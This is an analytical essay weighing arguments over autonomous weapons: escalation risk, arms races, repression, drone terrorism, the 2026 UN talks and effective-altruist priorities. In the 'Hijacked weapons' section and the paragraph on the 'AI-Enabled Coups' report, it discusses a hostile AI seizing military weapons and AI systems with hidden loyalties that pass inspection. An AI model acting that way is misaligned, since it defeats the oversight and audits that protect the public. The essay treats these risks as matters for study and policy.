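Bogosian replied that about 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states, so if automation cut this by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over thirty years. Aguirre had cited estimates of 0.5% to 20% for the probability of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades. Bogosian suggested 10% and 4 billion deaths as middle figures. Neither man calculated the proportional rise in this risk that would cancel out the lives saved, which is 650,000 divided by the expected deaths from nuclear war.

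| Assumptions | Deaths in a nuclear war | Probability | Expected deaths | Relative rise in risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's lowest | 1 billion | 0.5% | 5 million | 13% |
| Bogosian's middle | 4 billion | 10% | 400 million | 0.16% |
| Aguirre's highest | 7 billion | 20% | 1.4 billion | 0.05% |

On Bogosian's middle figures, the gain disappears if the probability of nuclear war rises from 10% to a little over 10.016%. He accepted that a relative rise of 10%, Aguirre's example, would outweigh the lives saved, but he thought such a rise too pessimistic. He conceded slightly more than he had to, because on Aguirre's lowest figures a 10% rise would mean 500,000 deaths, fewer than the 650,000 lives saved. But on Bogosian's own middle figures it would mean 40 million deaths, so his argument requires the relative rise to be below about one part in 600, not just below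 10%.

Bogosian also suggested that autonomous weapons would save soldiers in a large war, and that a nuclear war might not involve major attacks on cities. These points don't help his case much, because halving the expected deaths from nuclear war, or doubling the number of soldiers saved, only raises the middle break-even point to about 0.33%. He seems to have seen this problem, since he wrote that the nuclear risk now looked "much more important than some of these direct impacts".

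This is a large concession because Bogosian's main conclusion is about how likely the weapons are to do good. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the weapons don't affect the risk of nuclear war and a 10% chance that they raise it by 2%. That person thinks the weapons will probably do good, but the expected rise in risk is 0.2%, which is more than enough to cancel the gain on the middle figures.

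One weakness of Aguirre's inequality is that it shows how much a change in nuclear risk matters but not which way the risk will change. If autonomous weapons made nuclear war 0.16% less likely, for instance by deterring surprise attacks, their benefits would double. Nobody can measure an effect that small. The threshold is also so low that almost any weapon that matters to the great powers might cross it, and Bogosian reasonably asked for a comparison with hypersonic missiles and AI cyberweapons before effective altruists single out autonomous weapons. He also said that somebody, perhaps himself, should examine the escalation arguments closely. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) similarly recommended that researchers evaluate the escalatory potential of new systems and wargame more scenarios.

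### Military demand and AI safety

Many effective altruists fear that a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work that people can do, would leave too little time to make it safe. Bogosian doubted that autonomous weapons would add much to the competition in civilian industry. In both essays he wrote that, as far as anyone could tell, no military was at the cutting edge of AI. In 2017 he described armed forces as trying to adapt existing techniques without the best talent.

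In 2026 private companies still build the leading AI models, but armed forces can now buy from them. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes Claude Gov as a defence-focused AI from Anthropic, one of the leading companies. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) note that governments and technology companies are publicly disputing the conditions for military access to the most capable models. So Bogosian's claim about where the best research happens is still true, but it no longer implies that armies must rely on older techniques.

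This doesn't show that military demand is speeding up research. Armies can also use such models for planning or analysis without having any autonomous weapons, and a ban on the weapons would leave that demand in place. This fits Bogosian's 2017 argument that restricting AI in one or two domains would make little difference to a technology with so many uses.

Bogosian also hoped that high military safety standards would spread to civilian AI, helped by scrutiny from ethics panels and international watchdogs. Lee Sharkey pointed out that an arms race might have the opposite effect, because a country trying to outdo its rival's weapons may neglect safety. Bogosian replied that the same pressure exists with ordinary weapons. That is a fair defence of autonomous weapons against ordinary ones, but it makes exceptional safety standards harder to expect from military competition. Simmons-Edler and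 colleagues found that such competition has not so far produced binding standards.

This argument is also in tension with Bogosian's expectation that armies would develop their AI in secret, because methods that an army keeps secret can't do much for civilian developers.

### Does secrecy make a race safer?

One of the first commenters in 2017 worried that as AI became more important to their armies, states would find it harder to share information about it and coordinate its development. Bogosian answered that navies' secrecy about warship designs doesn't make cruise liners less safe. He also cited the formal model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) as evidence that uncertainty about rivals' abilities makes a race safer.

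In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team can therefore improve its chances of winning by taking fewer precautions, but if it wins, the risk of disaster is higher for everyone.

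Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 and both take full precautions. If the weaker team knows the size of the gap, it knows it can win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.9, which creates a disaster risk of slightly more than 10%. The stronger team can work this out too, and may cut its own precautions to stay ahead. If neither team knows the size of the gap, neither can tell whether such a cut would change the result, so taking the risk is less attractive.

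Bogosian reported this finding correctly, but it covers only information about the teams' capabilities. The commenter was also worried about coordination, which the model leaves out because every team acts for itself. *Racing to the precipice* also finds that additional teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger, and a military arms race could easily bring both.

Later work makes the benefit of secrecy less certain. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that revealing rivals' capabilities reduces competition if the states turn out to be far apart in capability, but increases the danger if they turn out to be close. Hostility also matters. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a state that is behind and only moderately hostile to the leader does not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

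Bogosian's 2019 summary says that an arms race "would probably increase the risk of misaligned AGI" (AGI whose goals conflict with what people want), and he never claimed that secrecy would make a race safe overall. He weighed this risk against the benefits of getting useful AI sooner, including help with dangers unrelated to AI. When Sharkey objected that those benefits depend on solving the safety problem first, Bogosian replied that AI probably won't cause an existential catastrophe, and that faster development is likely to be better in all the cases where it doesn't. As with nuclear war, a small increase in the chance of a very large loss could still outweigh the likely benefits.

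### Practice for governing AGI

Aguirre saw autonomous weapons as a rehearsal for AGI. In both cases, rivals have reasons to race, secrecy is likely, and the danger comes first from the technology's failures and later from its capabilities. He argued that institutions working on AI governance tended to leave out military matters, although military rivalry would be central to the worst kind of AGI race. The weapons were unpopular with the public and AI researchers, and few companies profited from the kinds he most wanted to prohibit, so he thought they offered military powers the easiest chance to show that they could agree on limits.

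Bogosian replied that a complete ban would take away the chance to practise building such systems safely, as people will have to do with AGI. He doubted that the Ottawa Treaty, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, had taught anyone much about AGI. He also expected defence companies to lobby for the weapons, and thought agreements on civilian AI or supercomputing would be easier to reach.

Aguirre answered that hardly anyone wants to ban every autonomous weapon, so engineers could still practise on defensive and non-lethal ones. He preferred a comparison with the Biological Weapons Convention, from which he believed governments had learned something about controlling dangerous technology. He thought an agreement on a supposedly easier subject, such as internet connectivity, would prove little because the stakes are low and almost nobody cares, whereas the aim was to reach agreement on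 something that matters to armies.

Aguirre has the stronger argument about bans, since his proposal would leave plenty of autonomous systems to work on. But his reply about easy agreements also applies to his own plan. The weapons he wanted to prohibit first were those with "relatively little real military advantage to major powers". Governments would learn something about definitions and inspections by giving those up, but less about how to stop a race for a technology that every major power considers vital. Another commenter pointed out that countries can all know they would be better off cooperating and still fail to do so, and Aguirre agreed.

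### Hijacked weapons

Autonomous weapons might also be dangerous because a hostile AI could take control of them. Bogosian thinks this hardly matters for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. It could manipulate people, use biotechnology or build its own robots, so taking away one set of weapons would not stop it. This argument is convincing for an AI that can do almost anything, but less so for one that could break into military networks yet could not build an army, because ready-made weapons would give it power it otherwise lacked. Another commenter on the 2017 post argued that military AI could become catastrophically dangerous before anyone creates a superintelligence.

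On the risk from human hackers, Bogosian again compares autonomous weapons with existing ones. A hacker who changed a guided bomb's coordinates could already kill many civilians, and remotely controlled robots are probably easier to hack than autonomous ones because they receive their orders over a communication channel. He admits that autonomy will make armies more vulnerable to hacking overall, but he expects them to guard against it because an enemy who seized an army's weapons would probably use them against the army's own troops. Armies do have this incentive, but it is weaker when the likely victims are foreign civilians.

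He also argues that a machine able to reason about military rules as well as a soldier would be sceptical of suspicious commands. But an intruder who replaces the machine's software doesn't need to persuade it. Aguirre also notes that an army may lose control of a weapon that can disobey its commander, while a weapon that can't disobey will carry out an order that a soldier might have refused.

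## Terrorism, repression at home and whether to campaign

A soldier's ability to refuse an order matters most when the order is to fire on his own people. In 2017 Geoffrey Miller asked Bogosian who would hold the "launch codes" of a robot army. If a president lost an election and refused to leave, Miller wrote, human soldiers and bodyguards would walk the loser out of the White House because they have learned to respect elections. But they could do nothing against robots that still obeyed the old president. Miller had no safe solution. If every citizen held a key and the weapons obeyed a vote, a majority could turn them on a minority.

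Bogosian answered that machines able to do all the work of officers and soldiers would probably have something like general intelligence, so people could demand that they have a decent moral compass. Another reader used Bogosian's own account of the artillery to argue that if soldiers already work as cogs in a machine, many narrow systems could together do an army's work even though none of them could judge an order. Bogosian said that narrow systems might be easier to guide ethically. That helps prevent mistakes, but it doesn't help if the person who sets the guidance is trying to seize power.

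Lee Sharkey argued that these weapons might remove a government's need to bargain with its population. Bogosian replied that most violent uprisings had been unjustified and that peaceful resistance works better anyway. A commenter who had read Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist who studies civil resistance, explained that peaceful movements win largely because people the regime depends on, including its soldiers, change sides. Bogosian's reassurance therefore relied on people whom automation would replace with robots that do not change sides.

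He also pointed out that governments already have fighter jets and armoured vehicles that no citizen can match. A reader answered that those machines need crews, so a ruler has to keep the support of many people. This is a better way to put the worry than firepower, because autonomous weapons would reduce the number of people who must agree before a government can use force.

### What Bogosian made of it in 2019

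*On AI Weapons* gave three recent examples of defection. Bogosian wrote that soldiers who broke with the government had helped the 2018 revolutions in Armenia and Sudan, and that the police and army had made Evo Morales step down in Bolivia. Morales had resigned three days before the essay appeared. The cases show that defection matters, but not that it always does good. Bolivians still dispute whether Morales was ousted in a coup. In Sudan, the generals who had removed Omar al-Bashir seized power from civilians in 2021, and the army and a paramilitary force went to war in 2023.

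Bogosian still saw only "weak overall reason" to think that the weapons would make revolutions harder. He argued that rebels could get AI too, and that they usually win by political means rather than in open battle. Machines used against a population might provoke a backlash, as armoured vehicles do. If force became hopeless, movements might turn to peaceful methods, which succeed more often. He admitted that this last argument was debatable. The commenter's point about Chenoweth weakens it further, because peaceful movements built their record of success in countries whose soldiers could defect.

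His most original argument is that automated armies may be less useful for keeping a ruler in power. A government can send the crew of an anti-aircraft gun to guard the presidential palace, but it can't send an automatic air-defence system to face a crowd. This is true of weapons designed for war between states, but a ruler who fears his own people would buy different machines. The gun crew is also both flexible and unreliable because people can decide what to do.

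Bogosian thought the weapons were about as likely to help, by stabilizing fragile states, as to harm, by making governments more autocratic. But he judged the possible harms more severe than the possible benefits, and concluded that there was a "noteworthy tail risk of serious autocracy", an unlikely but very bad outcome. If the odds are about equal and the harms are larger, a consequentialist should count the weapons' use for domestic control as a reason to oppose them, though Bogosian did not draw that conclusion.

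Bogosian later conceded that the extra stability would go mostly to bad regimes, because liberal states would be less likely to use the weapons for internal policing. This makes the balance worse, since stability was the main benefit he had set against the risk of autocracy, and it is worth much less if it mostly protects governments that people have good reason to overthrow. The commenter who prompted the concession thought that keeping the weapons from even some autocrats would be worth a great deal, though he did not believe the West could achieve this by disarming alone.

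### Mass killing by governments

Bogosian expected states with autonomous weapons to be "a bit less democidal" (democide is a government's deliberate killing of unarmed people). He claimed no special knowledge of the worst cases, but from what he had read, the killers in the Holocaust or Stalin's purges seldom objected to their work, so replacing them with machines would have changed little. He also thought machines would not rape, loot or take revenge. Smaller massacres often happen because soldiers or police act on their own prejudices, sometimes against the state's wishes, and he thought machines under public control would be an improvement in those cases.

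Historical research gives him some support. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), a study of a German police battalion in occupied Poland, describes a commander who offered to excuse men from a mass shooting. Only about a dozen of roughly 500 accepted at once, and although more dropped out during the day, the battalion still killed some 1,500 Jews. But the massacre took hundreds of men, and a government with autonomous weapons might not need them. Bogosian considered whether killers would refuse, and gave less thought to governments that never start a massacre because they can't find enough willing people.

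As a safeguard, Bogosian supported a rule "for the time being" that autonomous weapons must not target their own country's people, even if ordered to. He thought this was feasible because even facial recognition was controversial in American policing, but that is evidence only about the United States. The governments most likely to turn the weapons on their citizens are the least likely to adopt the rule, and outsiders would struggle to check whether they had.

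Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the problem at much greater length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. Like Miller, they observe that people who seize power have always needed others to help them, but they consider how AI might replace officials, analysts and engineers as well as soldiers. They worry about AI systems built to be loyal to a leader, systems with secret loyalties that inspectors miss, and a small group with sole access to the most powerful models. A secret loyalty would defeat Bogosian's rule, because a weapon could pass every test and still obey the wrong person during a coup. The report therefore recommends audits for hidden loyalties as well as rules that AI must follow the law. They also take coups in established democracies seriously, whereas Bogosian did not expect greater autocracy to be a major problem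 there.

### Small drones as weapons of mass destruction

FLI's argument about terrorism and mass killing also centers on very few people controlling force. Aguirre defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill many people directly, with very little support. He argues that small, cheap drones that find and kill people by themselves would qualify. Guns, tanks and aircraft don't, because the number of deaths grows roughly with the number of people doing the killing. He estimates that enough drones to kill as many people as a nuclear strike on a city could cost no more to make than nuclear weapons and far less to develop. He thinks leaders would be more willing to use them because they would leave buildings intact and could pick out victims by ethnicity, clothing or face.

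In 2017 a commenter made a simpler version of this argument, and Bogosian replied that a bullet already costs about a quarter of a dollar. The commenter answered that the main cost of shooting someone is labour, which autonomy reduces. Bogosian's general rule is a better reply: new weapons seldom favour one type of group for long, because its opponents can use them too. But as the commenter pointed out, guns, explosives and nuclear weapons each increased the number of people a small group could kill.

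When Bogosian debated Aguirre in 2020, he concentrated on the practical limits of drone attacks. He argued that small drones have little range or endurance, that most people are indoors or in vehicles at any moment, and that others would take shelter once the alarm spread. Cities could install defences no more advanced than the drones, he said, and an attack on the scale Aguirre imagined would need an industrial effort that no terrorist group could manage. Aguirre objected that Bogosian assumed that attack technology would make limited progress and that people would be willing to protect every vulnerable place. He added that this protection would itself be a heavy burden. Bogosian answered that defenders' technology would improve along with attackers'.

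Both men thought terrorists posed less danger than states. Aguirre said that smaller states that might make or buy the weapons posed a far greater risk, and that weapons sold to a state can end up with other groups. Bogosian's argument about industrial scale doesn't address this concern, because a small state can pay for a factory.

His 2019 discussion of terrorism has a weak point too. He doubted that terrorists could get military targeting software, but also said that civilian technology could easily serve the same purpose. If so, a military ban would do little to stop them, as he wanted to show, but the difficulty of stealing military software is no reason to worry less about them.

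Bogosian also said in 2020 that nobody seemed to be publicly developing drones like those in *Slaughterbots*, FLI's 2017 short film about swarms of tiny killer drones, and took this as a sign that they were "not so easy or useful". Aguirre referred him to the Kargu, a Turkish attack drone. A few months later, a United Nations panel reported that Kargu drones and similar weapons had pursued retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, and described them as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say whether they had killed anyone while operating this way. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that AI-based autonomous weapons had since been used in combat, and that both minor and major powers were developing them. Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that by November 2026 diplomats were alarmed about the use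 of such weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

So the remark has aged badly if it is about drones that choose their own targets, but better if it is about the film's swarms, since nobody is known to have carried out a mass killing with one. News reports can blur the difference between autonomous and piloted drones. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, writes of the growing deployment of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in a long list of wars, but most drones in those wars still have pilots.

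Piloted drones provide a rough test of Bogosian's argument about shelter. United Nations investigators counted almost 150 civilian deaths from drone attacks around Kherson in under a year. That is far below what Aguirre means by mass destruction, and people did keep the number of deaths down by staying indoors. But many residents fled, and those who remained could not safely shop or wait for a bus, a harm much like the one Aguirre had predicted.

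### Project Maven and the cost of stigma

Bogosian advised opponents of the weapons to seek a treaty without stirring up public hostility. His main example was Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It was not an autonomous weapon, because people decided when to strike, but Google gave up the work in 2018 after thousands of employees protested and some resigned. He also mentioned 57 scientists who called for a boycott of a South Korean university over a military AI centre, although the university denied that it would work on autonomous weapons.

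He concluded that fear of one kind of weapon spreads to technology that is easier to justify, and that the campaign has most effect in liberal democracies, whose strength he thought the world needed against Russia, China and Islamist insurgents. He even suggested that protest could make a treaty less likely, because Russia and China have less reason to make concessions in return for American restraint if they expect American engineers to refuse military work.

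Maven supports the first lesson better than the second. The Pentagon found other contractors, including the data-analysis company Palantir, and expanded the programme. In 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. The protest delayed the United States somewhat and deprived it of one very capable supplier, but it does not seem to have changed the balance of power or achieved much for the protesters.

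Aguirre found the advice strange because a government that wants others to give up a weapon has to say that the weapon is a problem and be willing in principle not to use it. He also thought the American position of the time was self-defeating, since the United States largely refrained from fielding fully autonomous weapons while opposing a treaty that would have restrained everyone else. (American policy in fact allowed such weapons with senior officials' approval.) Bogosian replied that he had been referring to telling people to abstain before any agreement exists. He added that a country can't credibly threaten to build a weapon unless it is willing to build it. He accepted that some weapons are bad enough for a country to renounce on its own, but thought others were only bad enough to justify a treaty.

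The history of biological weapons, Aguirre's preferred comparison, partly supports both men's arguments. Richard Nixon renounced such weapons for the United States in 1969, before any treaty, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, much as Aguirre would expect. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, the kind of outcome Bogosian feared.

### The talks up to December 2026

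Most governments now say they want rules. The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 with 152 votes, and 163 states supported the 2026 resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions are not binding. The weapons convention can produce binding rules, but only if all its members agree.

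Its review conference in November 2026 began with some momentum. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) had reported an agreed text in September, and Secretary-General António Guterres urged the delegates to move towards a binding instrument. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. After delegates argued overnight over a few words, the conference agreed to work on new rules for two more years. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) describes this as a decision to start drafting an international instrument, but Farge notes that the deal did not settle whether the rules would be binding.

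The result is a problem for both sides of the argument about stigma. Aguirre called this the easiest chance for military powers to show they could agree on limits, and six years later they have not done so. Bogosian was right that Western campaigners have little influence on Russia, whose objections weakened the deal. But he recommended working directly towards a treaty instead, and that faces the same objections as long as one state can block it.

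Some observers and former officers told Farge that states should consider negotiating elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 ban on landmines. About a hundred countries could probably write a treaty that way, but it would bind mainly those willing to do without the weapons. They may also change their minds. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, moved to leave the landmine treaty because they thought they might need mines. This fits Bogosian's reading of the research on arms control, which is that agreements tend to last only while the weapons are not vital to national security.

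A treaty under the weapons convention would also fail to address repression at home, the problem Bogosian ranked highest. The convention covers civil wars as well as wars between states, but it expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A government could sign the treaty and still use autonomous weapons against demonstrators, and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons would allow machines that injure or herd people. Anyone persuaded by Bogosian's third conclusion would need to work mainly on domestic law, procurement and the loyalty of AI systems, and secondarily on the talks in Geneva.

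### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Early in 2026 a dispute like the one over Project Maven arose, but this time the company's management objected rather than its staff. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

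Bogosian could count this as another case of a democracy's armed forces losing a leading supplier over autonomous weapons. But Amodei did not object to military AI in general. His company already supplied it, and he offered to help make autonomous weapons more reliable. That is close to the pressure for safety standards that Bogosian wanted instead of a campaign for a ban. Amodei's second refusal concerned what a government may do to its own citizens, which is close to the worry Bogosian had called neglected. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department almost immediately, so the dispute also shows how little one company can enforce alone.

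### Is it a good cause for effective altruists?

Bogosian's verdict on campaigning rests on adding up the weapons' good and bad effects. Effective altruists usually ask for more than that. They want to know how much good a given amount of money would do here compared with elsewhere, which depends roughly on

(rise in the chance of success × harm prevented by success) / cost

Bogosian mainly discusses whether campaigning would reduce harm or increase it. Even for domestic control, which he calls neglected, he doesn't estimate how many people work on it or what additional people could achieve. He admits he is uncertain about his verdict, and these estimates matter if there is a fair chance that he is wrong.

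Aguirre claims that the issue passes all three of the movement's usual tests. He bases its scale mainly on the risk of a major war. He calls it tractable partly because talks are under way, and neglected because few organisations work on it and the public hardly knows about it. The case for tractability looks weaker after the 2026 conference. Whether to campaign depends heavily on how much a donation would raise the chance of success, which neither he nor Bogosian estimates.

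Suppose that an effective treaty would save a million lives in expectation and that a campaign costs $10 million. If the campaign raises the chance of a treaty by one in 1,000, it saves a life for every $10,000. The cost per life falls to $1,000 if the campaign raises the chance by one in 100, and rises to $1 million if it raises the chance by one in 100,000. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for several thousand dollars. Someone who agrees with Aguirre about the danger could therefore still choose to fund malaria prevention instead.

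Bogosian asked for a comparison of autonomous weapons with hypersonic missiles and cyberweapons. Aguirre agreed that other new weapons deserved more attention, and added synthetic bioweapons to the list, but said this was no reason to ignore autonomous weapons. That is true, but a donor who can fund work on only one of these problems still needs the comparison.

One commenter on Aguirre's essay thought that lasting global totalitarianism might be about as likely as some of the catastrophes that effective altruists already work on. If autonomous weapons let autocrats survive without popular support, that could be among the weapons' worst effects. But the commenter added that the same reasoning might favour work on surveillance or global governance even more. Another commenter, on the LessWrong copy of the essay, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk*, did not expect a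 treaty to improve either the military use of machine learning or the development of AGI, and feared that it would use up the goodwill needed for more important regulation.

Christian Ruhl came closest to making the missing comparison in a 2022 report on autonomous weapons and military AI for Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving. Like Aguirre, he thought the most serious danger was that military AI would contribute to a war between great powers. But he thought much of the existing advocacy was for a ban that the main military powers were unlikely to accept, and that donors could do more by funding research and confidence-building measures between those powers, such as shared rules for avoiding and handling incidents. Effective altruists who followed this approach would be working in the field Bogosian wanted them to leave alone, but without joining the campaign he opposed.
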